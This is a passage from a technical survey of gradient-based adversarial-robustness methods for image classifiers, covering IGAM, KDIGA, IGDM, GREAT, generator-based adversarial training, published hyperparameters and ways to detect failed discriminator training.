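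Cropping multiplies the image by an identity matrix with the border pixels' rows deleted, so the teacher never receives the border and $g_t$ is exactly zero there. The student does use the border, so its gradient there is rarely zero. A discriminator given both gradients at full size could tell them apart from the border alone. Chan and colleagues therefore crop both gradients to the teacher's input size before passing them to the discriminator. The squared difference needs the same crop, or it will train the student not to use the border.

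The most extreme case used a teacher for handwritten digits to train a CIFAR-10 student. The teacher was a publicly available network with two convolutional layers, adversarially trained on MNIST, and it took 28×28 greyscale images. The student was a Wide-ResNet for 32×32 colour photographs. To convert a photograph for the teacher, the method averages the three colour channels, so a pixel with values (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) becomes a grey 0.6, and then crops two pixels from each side. If the derivative of the teacher's loss with respect to that grey value is 0.03, each of the three colour values receives a derivative of 0.01. The crop removes 240 of the 1,024 pixel positions, so without the matching crop nearly a quarter of the teacher's gradient would be blank.

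Anyone rebuilding this case has to deal with a similar giveaway in colour. The averaging makes the teacher's gradient identical in all three channels, while the gradient of a student that uses colour will differ between them. One remedy is to sum each gradient over the three channels before the comparison. The sum is the derivative for changing all three values together, which is the only kind of colour change the teacher can detect. This does not constrain the student's response to other colour changes, including ones an attacker may exploit.

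The MNIST teacher worked surprisingly well, with its student classifying 93.6% of clean images correctly and 43.5% under PGD20 at 8/255. The same teacher network, with its last layer refitted to CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, got only 33.4% of clean images right and 0.12% under PGD20. Chan and colleagues suggest that a refitted teacher may hold its predictions steady under attack even when they are wrong, but the attack overturned almost all of this teacher's correct predictions. The student's accuracy under PGD therefore probably didn't come from copying the teacher's stability on these photographs. The matching may have worked partly as a general constraint on the student's gradients, or it may have made PGD less effective without removing the adversarial examples.

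### Matching gradients directly

A simpler design leaves the discriminator out. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, started from knowledge distillation, in which a student learns to reproduce a teacher's class probabilities as well as the labels. Their method, KDIGA, adds the distance between the two input gradients:

$$\lambda_{\text{CE}} L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL} + \lambda_{\text{IGA}}\,\|g_s - g_t\|_2$$

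Here KL is the divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities, computed after dividing both networks' scores by a temperature $T$. The distance is not squared, so its training signal does not shrink as the gradients approach each other. The teacher and student work on the same task, and KDIGA needs no refitting or adversarial examples.

Shao and colleagues prove that a perfect student is at least as robust as its teacher if both networks are linear within the radius considered. The proof has two gaps. First, a perfect student has zero loss on every training image, which requires probability 1 for the true class. Both input gradients are then zero, so matching them conveys nothing. Second, even with less extreme probabilities, equal input gradients don't imply equal Jacobians. For example, if the predicted probabilities are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the first class is correct, the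 input gradient is $-0.4J_1 + 0.2J_2 + 0.2J_3$, where $J_i$ is the gradient of the logit for class $i$. Adding any vector to $J_2$ and subtracting it from $J_3$ leaves this sum unchanged but changes how the student reacts to perturbations.

Their more general bound needs no such assumptions. For a perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$,

$$|L_s(x+\delta) - L_t(x+\delta)| \le \gamma_s + \gamma_t + L_s(x) + L_t(x) + \epsilon\,\|g_s - g_t\|$$

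where $L_s$ and $L_t$ are the two classification losses, and $\gamma_s$ and $\gamma_t$ measure how far each departs from its linear approximation within $\epsilon$. KDIGA reduces the last term, but nothing in its loss directly controls $\gamma_s$.

Matching the teacher's gradient at an image does not determine how the student's loss behaves a few pixel levels away. On CIFAR-10, Shao and colleagues compared KDIGA with adversarially robust distillation (ARD), which trains the student to give adversarial examples the teacher's output for the clean image. The two students' gradients were almost equally close to the teacher's, with mean distances of 0.587 for KDIGA and 0.569 for ARD. But at 4/255 the KDIGA student's loss departed about twice as far from its linear approximation as the ARD student's did, and its accuracy under PGD20 was 30.2%, compared with 49.5% for ARD.

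The AutoAttack results for KDIGA come from 1,000 ImageNet test images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A ResNet-18 student of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 31.9% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.003, compared with 42.5% for its teacher and 0.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18. At 0.01, about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255, the student kept 3.9% and the teacher 30.0%. The student was therefore robust at very small epsilons but lost most of that robustness well below 4/255, the epsilon used to train the teacher. A student of an ordinary vision transformer, a network that uses attention layers instead of convolutions, kept 25.0% at 0.003, although its teacher kept only 6.0%. As with the digits teacher, some of the gain seems to come from constraining the gradient, whatever the target.

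### Matching gradients through outputs

Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, found that direct matching adds little once the student trains on adversarial examples. They added it to ARD on CIFAR-100 with thirteen weights. ARD alone had an AutoAttack accuracy of 24.77%, and the best weight raised this to only 25.33%. Larger weights reduced the mean distance between the student's and teacher's gradients from 0.142 to 0.104, but their cosine similarity stayed near 0.44 and clean accuracy fell by ten points or more. The student's gradients had probably become shorter without turning towards the teacher's, as one would expect from the one-pixel example. Lee and colleagues mention IGAM's discriminator as a possible remedy but did not test it.

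Shao and colleagues had reported a larger gain from the same combination, which raised accuracy under PGD20 on CIFAR-10 from 20.7% to as much as 27.5%. But their ARD baseline was weak because it gave half the weight to the classification loss on clean images. With ARD, the same student architecture reached 48% to 52% in Lee and colleagues' experiments, depending on the teacher.

Their own method, IGDM, compares how the two networks' outputs change across the image. If $f$ is close to linear around $x$, then $f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta) \approx 2J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. The added loss is

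$$D\big(f_s(x+\delta) - f_s(x-\delta),\; f_t(x+\delta) - f_t(x-\delta)\big)$$

with $\delta$ taken from the adversarial example that training has already computed, and $D$ here a measure of discrepancy such as the KL divergence. If the teacher's score for a class falls from 2.0 to 1.4 between the two points, a student whose score falls from 5.0 to 4.4 matches it perfectly. The comparison covers every class but only one direction per training step, whereas the input gradient covers every direction but merges the classes into one weighted sum. It also needs no double backpropagation.

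The approximation holds only for adversarially trained networks. In three such teachers, the error was 1.2% to 1.6% of the output under random noise of up to 8/255. In an ordinary network, the error grew throughout training. IGDM can therefore improve adversarial training but not replace it.

Lee and colleagues added IGDM to plain PGD adversarial training and to several distillation methods. Among these methods, ARD trains with an attack that raises the student's classification loss, while RSLAD's attack pushes the student's output away from the teacher's output for the clean image (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *MMARD*). AdaAD's attack uses the teacher's output for the perturbed image. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for ResNet-18 students, whose teachers scored 38.83% on CIFAR-100 and 56.94% on CIFAR-10.

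| Base method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with IGDM | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 18.86% | 29.16% | 41.12% | 49.63% |
| ARD | 24.77% | 28.79% | 49.49% | 50.20% |
| RSLAD | 26.76% | 29.78% | 52.13% | 53.10% |
| AdaAD | 28.06% | 30.32% | 52.79% | 54.02% |

Plain adversarial training gains the most from adding IGDM, partly because it had no teacher before. The distillation methods gain about one point on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues chose IGDM's weight by grid search for each combination of method, teacher and student, but kept the base methods at their published settings. Tuning may therefore explain part of the distillation methods' smaller gains.

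One control experiment separates the effect of the teacher's information from that of merely flattening the student. Replacing the teacher's output difference with zero improved ARD on CIFAR-100 from 24.77% to at most 25.98%, while the real target raised it to 28.79%. At least in this setting, most of the gain depended on the information in the teacher's gradients.

A student can also copy a robust teacher's activations on clean images. *MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) trains the student to match the strongest activation in each channel of the teacher's layers, using blends of pairs of training images. A Wide-ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 53.93% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 90.76% clean accuracy. Training the student required neither adversarial examples nor double backpropagation, so this result sets a demanding standard for IGAM. Awais and colleagues list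 no AutoAttack result for IGAM.

### The cost of the teacher

All the strongest results above rely on an adversarially trained teacher, and training it can take more computation than it saves. For one set of CIFAR-10 students, Chan and colleagues adversarially trained a Wide-ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64×64 pixels. That is twice as many images as CIFAR-10, each with four times as many pixels, so one pass through the data took about eight times as much computation as a pass of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. IGAM saves computation when a suitable robust model is already available, as the MNIST teacher was, or when one teacher serves many students. Chan and colleagues' reported training time for IGAM includes refitting the last layer but not the teacher's adversarial training, which anyone without a robust model has to add.

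## Other min-max games that use a classifier's gradients

*Gradient Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Sinha, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2018) introduced GREAT, a method that predates JARN and IGAM. It trains an auxiliary network to predict an image's class from the classifier's input gradient alone, and trains the classifier to prevent this. Unlike the discriminators in JARN and IGAM, the auxiliary network doesn't compare gradients with a reference, so GREAT needs neither JARN's photographs nor IGAM's robust teacher.

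The gradient reveals the class because it is calculated using the label. In $g = \sum_c (p_c - y_c) J_c$, only the true class's row has a negative weight. An attacker can compute the gradient with "truck" as the label and step against it, towards images the classifier labels as trucks. Sinha and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could not target a class this way if the gradient were the same for every label.

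Taken literally, this condition forces the input gradient to be zero. Changing the label from class $a$ to class $b$ changes the gradient by $J_a - J_b$, so the gradients agree for all labels only if all rows of the Jacobian are equal. Since the weights $p_c - y_c$ add up to zero, the input gradient is then zero. But GREAT's training only requires the auxiliary network to fail, and gradients that look like noise achieve this just as well as gradients of zero. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged that this obfuscates the gradient and leaves the classifier open to iterative attacks, so they added a second component to the defence.

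### Gradient reversal

One training step uses clean images only.

1. Run the classifier on an image and compute the classification loss.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the pixels, keeping only the true class's part of the signal at the class scores. This gives $\tilde g = (p_y - 1) J_y$. Sinha and colleagues also tried the full gradient, with worse results.
3. Give $\tilde g$ to the auxiliary network as if it were an image, and compute the cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{aux}}$ of its guess.
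4. Update the auxiliary network to lower $L_{\text{aux}}$.
5. Backpropagate $L_{\text{aux}}$ to $\tilde g$ and multiply the result by $-\alpha$. This is the reversal.
6. Backpropagate the reversed signal to the classifier's weights, add the ordinary training signal, and update the classifier.

Suppose that $L_{\text{aux}}$ has a derivative of −0.4 with respect to one entry of $\tilde g$, so raising that entry would make the class easier to guess. Without the reversal, gradient descent would train the classifier to raise it. With $\alpha = 1$, the classifier receives +0.4 instead and learns to lower the entry. The classifier therefore minimises $L_{\text{cls}} - \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$, while the auxiliary network minimises $L_{\text{aux}}$. If the classifier hides the class completely, the auxiliary network can only guess, and its loss on the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 is $\log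 10$, about 2.30. A loss near 2.30 doesn't prove that the class is hidden, because the auxiliary network may have failed to learn.

Step 6 is double backpropagation. Since $\tilde g$ comes from a backward pass through the classifier, the reversed signal enters at the pixels and travels forwards, layer by layer. Sinha and colleagues found that networks with skip connections worked better, and explained that these connections help carry the signal in both directions.

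### Extra weight on classes with similar gradients

The second component, gradient-adversarial cross-entropy (GREACE), uses the auxiliary network's guesses to change the classifier's ordinary training signal. If $s_c$ is the auxiliary network's probability for class $c$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score $f_c$ becomes

$$p_c - y_c + \beta\, s_c\,\mathbb{1}[c \ne y]$$

Suppose the classifier assigns a photograph of a cat the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and truck. The usual derivatives are (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If the auxiliary network's probabilities are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and $\beta = 2$, the new derivatives are (−0.3, 1.0, 0.3). Training now pushes the dog score down five times as hard, because the gradient for this cat resembles those for dogs.

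The formula is meant to separate classes that are easy to confuse, but training with it can also keep lowering the scores of wrong classes on images that the classifier already gets right. This happens because the usual derivatives vanish as the classifier's probability for the right class approaches 1, while the added term remains as long as the auxiliary network assigns any probability to the wrong classes. Lowering these scores further makes the input gradient of the loss extremely small, which can cause gradient masking.

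### GREAT's results

Sinha and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for the classifier and another for the auxiliary network. They gradually raised $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to its final value, which was 2 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. The attacks were FGSM and a ten-step version of it, with an epsilon of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on SVHN, or about 25/255 and 51/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They trained the comparison network on an equal mix of clean images and FGSM examples, which is a weaker defence than adversarial training with PGD.

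| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | FGSM | Ten-step | SVHN clean | FGSM | Ten-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.32% | 32.75% | 1.99% | 96.20% | 45.97% | 6.26% |
| FGSM examples | 89.91% | 56.88% | 16.73% | 94.92% | 58.70% | 8.41% |
| GREAT | 91.95% | 47.51% | 15.45% | 95.58% | 45.95% | 5.95% |
| GREACE | 89.84% | 77.90% | 72.40% | 93.71% | 73.65% | 80.13% |
| GREAT and GREACE | 89.97% | 81.28% | 77.04% | 93.90% | 74.12% | 79.36% |

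Hiding the class added little robustness by itself. On CIFAR-10, GREAT helped against FGSM but lost most of its accuracy under the ten-step attack, which Sinha and colleagues took as a sign of obfuscated gradients. On SVHN, it made no difference to either attack. GREAT was meant to stop attacks that take a single step towards a chosen class, but it barely hindered them. When that class was picked at random, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 12.78%, compared with 10.43% for the ordinary network.

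The rows with GREACE look much better but are hard to believe. On SVHN, accuracy is higher under ten steps than under one, although an iterative attack that works properly should lower accuracy at least as much. On CIFAR-10, the combined method's 77.04% exceeds the AutoAttack accuracy of the top model on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. That model scores 73.71% at 8/255, with a far larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. The targeted attack may also have been faulty, because a single step towards a chosen class left the ordinary SVHN network at exactly its clean accuracy of 96.20%, while an untargeted step of the same size cut it to 45.97%. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of digits, but a mistake in the attack seems more likely.

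### Telling student from teacher

In GREAT's version for knowledge distillation, the auxiliary network learns to distinguish a student's input gradients from a teacher's. The student minimises $(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{cls}}$ plus $\alpha$ times the same discriminator term that IGAM used a year later. The teachers were ordinary networks and the aim was clean accuracy, so Sinha and colleagues did not test whether robustness transfers.

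The experiments used $\alpha = 0.1$. On CIFAR-10, a five-layer student of a ResNet-18 reached 85.72% with GREAT, 85.69% with ordinary distillation, 84.98% with direct gradient matching and 84.74% without a teacher. With only 5% of the training images, the student reached 66.55% with GREAT, 66.45% with distillation, 66.50% with direct matching and 65.41% without a teacher. GREAT's small lead over direct matching gives only slight support for using a discriminator. Its clearest advantage was that it needed less tuning. On a reduced ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, with settings chosen on CIFAR-10, distillation lowered the student's accuracy from 59.24% to 51.72%, while GREAT raised it to 59.80%. At 224×224, however, GREAT's student reached 56.31%, compared with 58.02% for one trained alone.

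### Networks that learn to attack

A second network can also use the input gradient to build a perturbation. If $a_\phi$ is an attacker network with weights $\phi$, training takes the form

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\, x + a_\phi(x, g),\, y)\big]$$

This is adversarial training with an attacker network in place of PGD. The classifier is trained to label perturbed images correctly, and no term in its loss directly constrains the input gradient $g$. FGSM is the special case $a(x, g) = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. If the attacker's perturbations stay within $\epsilon$, the loss they produce cannot exceed the inner maximum that PGD approximates, so the classifier's training loss can be low simply because the attacker is weak.

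The attacker's input $g$ depends on the classifier's weights, and the software may differentiate through $g$ when it updates the classifier. Training could then reward gradient masking, because the classifier's loss would fall if its gradients became useless to the attacker. Treating the finished perturbation as fixed data, as adversarial training with PGD does, avoids this.

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, built an early version, GAT. Their generator $G$ reads $\Delta$, the derivative of the true class's probability with respect to the pixels. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, $\Delta = -p_y\,g$, which is the input gradient rescaled and with its sign reversed. The generator minimises

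$$p_y\big(x + G(\Delta)\big) + c\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

and the classifier minimises the average of its losses on $x$ and on $x + G(\Delta)$. The penalty weight $c$ takes the place of a fixed epsilon. If it is too low, the perturbations become huge, and if it is too high, they vanish. Lee and colleagues saw an advantage in letting the size vary from image to image, but the classifier then never trains for a stated limit.

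They updated the two networks in turn, arguing that the generator stays near its optimum if the classifier changes slowly enough. But they set the classifier's learning rate to 0.001 and the generator's to 0.000001, so the generator may well have lagged behind. They tested robustness only against single-step attacks under an l2 limit. The clearest gain was in clean accuracy, which rose from 77.48% to 80.33% for a small network on CIFAR-10 and from 44.32% to 50.44% on CIFAR-100, averaged over 50 runs. Adversarial training against strong attacks usually lowers clean accuracy, so GAT probably worked more as data augmentation than as a defence. Training also took three to four times as long as with FGSM-style examples.

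### What the attacker needs to know

In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested how much the gradient matters to an attacker network. The network ends in a tanh scaled by epsilon, which keeps every perturbation within the limit. One attacker received only the image, and another also received the input gradient. A two-step attacker applied the same network twice, recomputing the gradient at the perturbed image for the second step. The table gives the accuracy of a Wide-ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.031, about 8/255.

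| Training | Clean | PGD20 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | 1,311 |
| Attacker with image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | 294 |
| Attacker with image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 618 |
| Two-step attacker | 85.35% | 54.32% | 805 |

The method failed completely without the gradient. An attack network that receives only the image can adapt to changes in the classifier only through its own slow training, whereas the gradient gives it current information at every step. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) describes another attack network, which receives the image and optionally its label, and reports that learned attacks differ from gradient-based ones. A classifier's resistance to one type of attack is therefore no evidence that it will resist the other.

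Training against the attackers that receive gradients beat PGD training and took about half to two-thirds as long, though an epoch of ordinary training took only 107 seconds. Jiang and colleagues took the PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from earlier work, so the comparison is fairer on CIFAR-100, where they trained every network themselves. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD20 was 23.75% for PGD training, 28.67% with one attacker step and 31.03% with two.

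They also checked for gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, 100 PGD steps lowered the one-step method's accuracy from 51.17% to 47.72%, as expected if the attack works. With 100,000 random perturbations per image, accuracy was 82.67%. On CIFAR-100, very large perturbations reduced accuracy to zero. These checks make severe masking less likely, but the results depend on the attacker network's design and the attack used for testing. With a slimmer attacker network, the one-step method had 53.02% accuracy under PGD20 but only 42.72% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the gap between class scores.

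Jiang and colleagues also added their attacker to adversarial interpolation training, which moves an image's features towards those of another image and alters its label. Accuracy under PGD20 rose from 75.33% to 80.87%. But RobustBench lists only 36.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a similar network trained by interpolation alone, so both PGD20 figures probably overstate robustness by a wide margin.

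A deterministic attacker always produces the same perturbation for the same input and classifier, which limits what the classifier can learn from it. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) mentions a similar lack of diversity in multi-step gradient attacks as a reason for using generative models. In *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used a recursive generator, which builds a perturbation over several passes. The generator is also stochastic, so it can produce different perturbations for one image. The CIFAR-10 settings in their code repository, *l2l da*, include ten generator iterations and a separate weight for diversity.

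On RobustBench, Jang and colleagues' ResNet-20 has a clean accuracy of 78.91% and an accuracy of 34.95% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network has 87.14% and 44.04%, but it is a much larger Wide-ResNet, so we cannot tell from the gap which attacker is better for training. Training with the learned attacker still produced robustness that holds up under AutoAttack. Jang and colleagues state in the repository that they chose when to stop training by test performance, so their result is somewhat optimistic.

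Every method in the table below also trains the classifier to label clean images correctly, except Jiang and colleagues' method, which trains it only on perturbed images.

| Method | What the second network sees | What it outputs | What else the classifier is rewarded for | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARN | Images and adapted input gradients | Probability of a real image | Gradients that pass for images | Random noise only |
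| IGAM | Teacher and student gradients | Probability of a teacher gradient | Gradients that match the teacher's | No |
| GREAT, defence | The true class's part of the input gradient | A guess at the class | Gradients that hide the class | No |
| GREAT, distillation | Teacher and student gradients | Probability of a teacher gradient | Gradients that pass for the teacher's | No |
| GAT | Gradient of the true class's probability | A perturbation | Correct labels under perturbation | Yes |
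| Jiang and colleagues' gradient attackers | Image and input gradient | A perturbation | Correct labels under perturbation | Yes |

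## Choosing the settings and spotting failed training

Anyone who runs JARN or IGAM has to choose the weight of the discriminator term, the size of the discriminator, how often to update it, how much noise to add to the images and when to switch the term on. Chan and colleagues published one combination per dataset for JARN. They chose the IGAM settings by grid search, but do not name the attack they used to compare them. In the table, $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ is the weight of the discriminator term and $\lambda_{\text{diff}}$ is the weight of the squared difference between the student's and teacher's gradients. The last column gives the number of classifier updates for each discriminator update.

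| Method and target task | $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ | $\lambda_{\text{diff}}$ | Discriminator layers (channels) | Classifier updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARN, MNIST | 1 | none | 2 (64–128) | 10 |
| JARN, SVHN | 5 | none | 5 (16–256) | 20 |
| JARN, CIFAR-10 | 1 | none | 5 (32–512) | 20 |
| IGAM, CIFAR-10, MNIST teacher | 1 | 100 | 5 (16–256) | 10 |
| IGAM, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet teacher, resizing | 5 | 10 | 4 (8–64) | 5 |
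| The same, centre padding | 2 | 20 | 4 (8–64) | 5 |
| The same, random padding | 1 | 10 | 4 (8–64) | 5 |
| The same, learned enlargement | 1 | 10 | 4 (8–64) | 5 |
| IGAM, CIFAR-100, MNIST teacher | 0.1 | 200 | 5 (16–256) | 5 |
| IGAM, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 teacher | 2 | 10 | 5 (16–256) | 10 |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-10 teacher, resizing | 0.1 | 200 | 4 (8–64) | 5 |
| The same, cropping | 2 | 50 | 4 (8–64) | 5 |
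| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-100 teacher, resizing | 0.1 | 200 | 4 (8–64) | 5 |
| The same, cropping | 0.5 | 200 | 4 (8–64) | 5 |

### From the weight to the starting epoch

The published weights vary too widely to provide a default. In IGAM, $\lambda_{\text{diff}}$ ranges from 2 to 2,000 times $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$. The large values are partly due to the small scale of the squared gradient differences. If the two gradients differ by 0.001 at each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, their squared difference is only 0.003, and a weight of 100 raises it to 0.3, about the size of a classification loss. Doubling both gradients would quadruple the penalty, so a weight tuned for one teacher may not suit another.

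A more portable guide is the ratio

$$\frac{\|\lambda_{\text{adv}}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cls}}\|}$$

which compares how strongly the two terms change the classifier's weights. A ratio near zero means that the discriminator term is idle, however large its weight. If the ratio stays far above one, the classifier will probably lose clean accuracy.

The discriminators are all small. Assuming 3×3 filters, JARN's CIFAR-10 discriminator would have about 1.6 million weights and IGAM's smallest about 24,000, while a Wide-ResNet classifier has tens of millions. Starting with a small discriminator is safer because it can be enlarged if it proves too weak, while one that is too strong gives the classifier almost nothing to learn from.

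The update interval serves the same purpose. Chan and colleagues updated JARN's discriminator once every 20 classifier updates, which is about 20 times in a CIFAR-10 epoch of 391 updates with batches of 128. The pseudocode updates the discriminator at every step, so following it would train the discriminator twenty times as much as they did.

JARN uses the same symbol, $\epsilon$, for its noise width and the attack limit, which suggests that the noise width is also 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the colour datasets. Changing the width requires a new baseline trained with noise alone. In Chan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, noise alone gave 7.48% accuracy under PGD20, about half of JARN's 15.5%, but on MNIST it gave almost no accuracy under PGD. The noise also affects the discriminator, which compares the input gradients with the noisy images. On MNIST, where the noise is strong enough to see,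 this rewards the classifier for producing grainy gradients.

Chan and colleagues used JARN's term only in the last 25% of epochs, after finding that this gave similar robustness to using it throughout. IGAM's student models were trained with a discriminator for all 200 epochs. Starting late saves time, but the discriminator and adaptor are then still untrained when the classifier is already confident on most training images. Raising the term's weight gradually, as Sinha and colleagues did in GREAT, gives the new networks time to train.

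### IGAM's ablations on CIFAR-100

Chan and colleagues varied each of IGAM's two weights while holding the other fixed, using a CIFAR-100 student with a CIFAR-10 teacher.

| $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ | $\lambda_{\text{diff}}$ | Clean accuracy | PGD20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 78.4% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 77.4% | 4.34% |
| 1 | 10 | 74.3% | 7.37% |
| 2 | 10 | 62.4% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 5 | 62.9% | 21.7% |
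| 2 | 2.5 | 61.8% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 0 | 58.9% | 16.0% |

The discriminator term accounts for most of the accuracy under PGD20. With only the squared difference, the student stays close to an ordinary network, which had 78.7% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD20. With both terms at full strength, it is close to an adversarially trained network, which had 60.4% clean accuracy and 23.5% under PGD20. Most of the change comes between weights of 1 and 2, where accuracy under attack triples and clean accuracy falls by 12 points. The largest weight tested was 2, so the best weight may be higher. Adding the squared difference to the discriminator term improves both accuracies.

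These figures cannot show how much of the gain is real robustness, because PGD20 was the only attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the student whose teacher used a learned enlargement had 32.4% accuracy under PGD20 but only 18.7% under 100 steps. A proportional drop would take the best CIFAR-100 student from 21.7% to 12.5%. The loss of clean accuracy doesn't show whether the robustness is real either, because real robustness usually lowers clean accuracy, but so does any regulariser that is too strong. The ablation also has no control with a meaningless target, like the zero target Lee and colleagues used for IGDM, so it can't separate the effect of learning from the teacher from the effect of simply constraining the student's gradients.

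### How training fails

A failed run can have normal classification loss and clean accuracy, so failure has to be detected from other quantities. These are best logged every few hundred steps on a fixed batch of held-out images. Most remedies come from research on image generation, and no published work has tested them on input gradients.

The discriminator may learn to tell reference samples from the classifier's gradients almost immediately, which leaves the classifier with hardly any training signal. Logging the discriminator's average output separately for each makes this visible. If it averages 0.99 on reference samples and 0.01 on gradients, the adversarial loss is −0.02, compared with −1.39 when it outputs 0.5 on both. The remedies already used on gradients are updating the discriminator less often, JARN's adaptor and IGAM's matching crops. If none of them helps, comparing the minimum,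 maximum and mean of the reference samples with those of the gradients may reveal a difference in range that makes the two trivial to tell apart.

One remedy carried over from image generation is to change the loss. The simplest change is to use $-\log D(u)$, as Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for GANs. *Generative Models* (2026) describes another, the least-squares GAN, whose discriminator can output any number and trains on squared errors. If its target for reference samples is 1 and it outputs 0.01 for one of the classifier's input gradients, the classifier's loss is $(0.01 - 1)^2$. The slope of this loss with respect to the discriminator's output is about −2, so the signal stays strong no matter how clearly the discriminator separates the samples.

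A further option, also from image generation, is to penalise a discriminator whose score changes too steeply. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, studied two such penalties:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\|\nabla_r s(r)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\,\|\nabla_u s(u)\|^2$$

Here $s$ is the discriminator's score before the sigmoid, $r$ is a reference sample, $u$ is a generated one and $\gamma$ is the penalty's strength. In their test on images of stacked digits, training with $R_1$ alone soon diverged, while training with both penalties was stable. The discriminator's slope on generated samples had exploded, which $R_1$ does not prevent. The slope is therefore worth logging on both reference and generated samples, especially as the two values tend to drift apart when a discriminator starts to overfit.

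A penalty strength chosen for a discriminator on images does not suit IGAM's raw gradients. If gradient entries are around 0.001 and pixel values around 0.5, the discriminator needs a slope 500 times as steep to separate gradients as well as it separates images, which makes the penalty on its slope 250,000 times as large. Multiplying the student's and teacher's gradients by the same constant corrects this and still lets the discriminator detect a student whose gradients are too large.

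Two simpler precautions from Huang and colleagues are to leave batch normalisation out of the discriminator and to train it without momentum. The penalties rely on each sample being scored independently, but batch normalisation makes a sample's score depend on the others in its batch.

A discriminator can also succeed by memorising its reference set, as *Beyond a Single Mode* (2025) describes for image GANs. In JARN, the discriminator would then give much higher outputs on training images than on held-out ones. The usual remedy is to augment the reference and generated samples in the same way, for example by flipping both at random.

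The opposite failure is a discriminator that learns nothing. Its outputs stay near 0.5 and the adversarial loss near −1.39, as they would if the classifier had matched the reference perfectly. To tell the two cases apart, one can freeze the classifier and train a fresh discriminator on its gradients for a few hundred steps. If the fresh discriminator soon separates them from the reference, the original was too weak or trained too rarely, and it needs more channels or more frequent updates, both within the range of published settings for gradients. In IGAM, the cause may be that raw gradients are too small to move the discriminator's output away from 0.5. The remedy is again to multiply both sets of gradients by a constant, though no published experiment has tested this.

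In JARN, the adaptor may learn to make any gradient acceptable to the discriminator, so that the adversarial loss falls while the classifier hardly changes. One check is to compute an ordinary classifier's gradients, refit a copy of the adaptor to them for a few hundred steps against the current discriminator, and log the discriminator's average output. If these gradients score as high as the JARN classifier's, the improvement came from the adaptor. The only safeguard anyone has tried on gradients is Chan and colleagues' use of a single 1×1 convolution as the adaptor. Untested additions include lowering the adaptor's learning rate or freezing the adaptor once its output has the right range.

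The adaptor can also block the training signal if its tanh saturates. At an output of 0.99, the tanh's slope is about 0.02, so only about 2% of the signal passes through. Saturation is likely on MNIST because nearly all the pixels are black or white, and the adaptor can imitate them only with outputs near ±1. It can be measured by the share of adapted values beyond ±0.99.

Confident predictions cause another failure because they shrink the loss gradient. When the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.9999, many of the gradient's entries may round to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, especially if the software averages the loss over the batch. Summing the loss instead and computing the gradient in 32-bit arithmetic prevents this rounding, but the gradients still differ in size from image to image. Logging the median norms of the loss gradient and the gradient of $f_y - f_j$ helps with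 diagnosis, where $f_y$ is the true class's score and $f_j$ is the highest score among the other classes. If only the first norm falls, the classifier has become more confident without becoming less sensitive to its input.

IGAM shows that the discriminator term can run from the start, before the classifier becomes confident. Another remedy is to give the discriminator the gradient of a difference between class scores, $f_y - f_j$, instead of the loss gradient. Chan and colleagues support JARN with a robustness bound that involves the gradient of the difference between the two highest scores, but they trained only the loss gradient. The gradient of a single class score would be a poor substitute. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that an ordinary classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.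 For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes every score's gradient but none of the predicted probabilities. The added function cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

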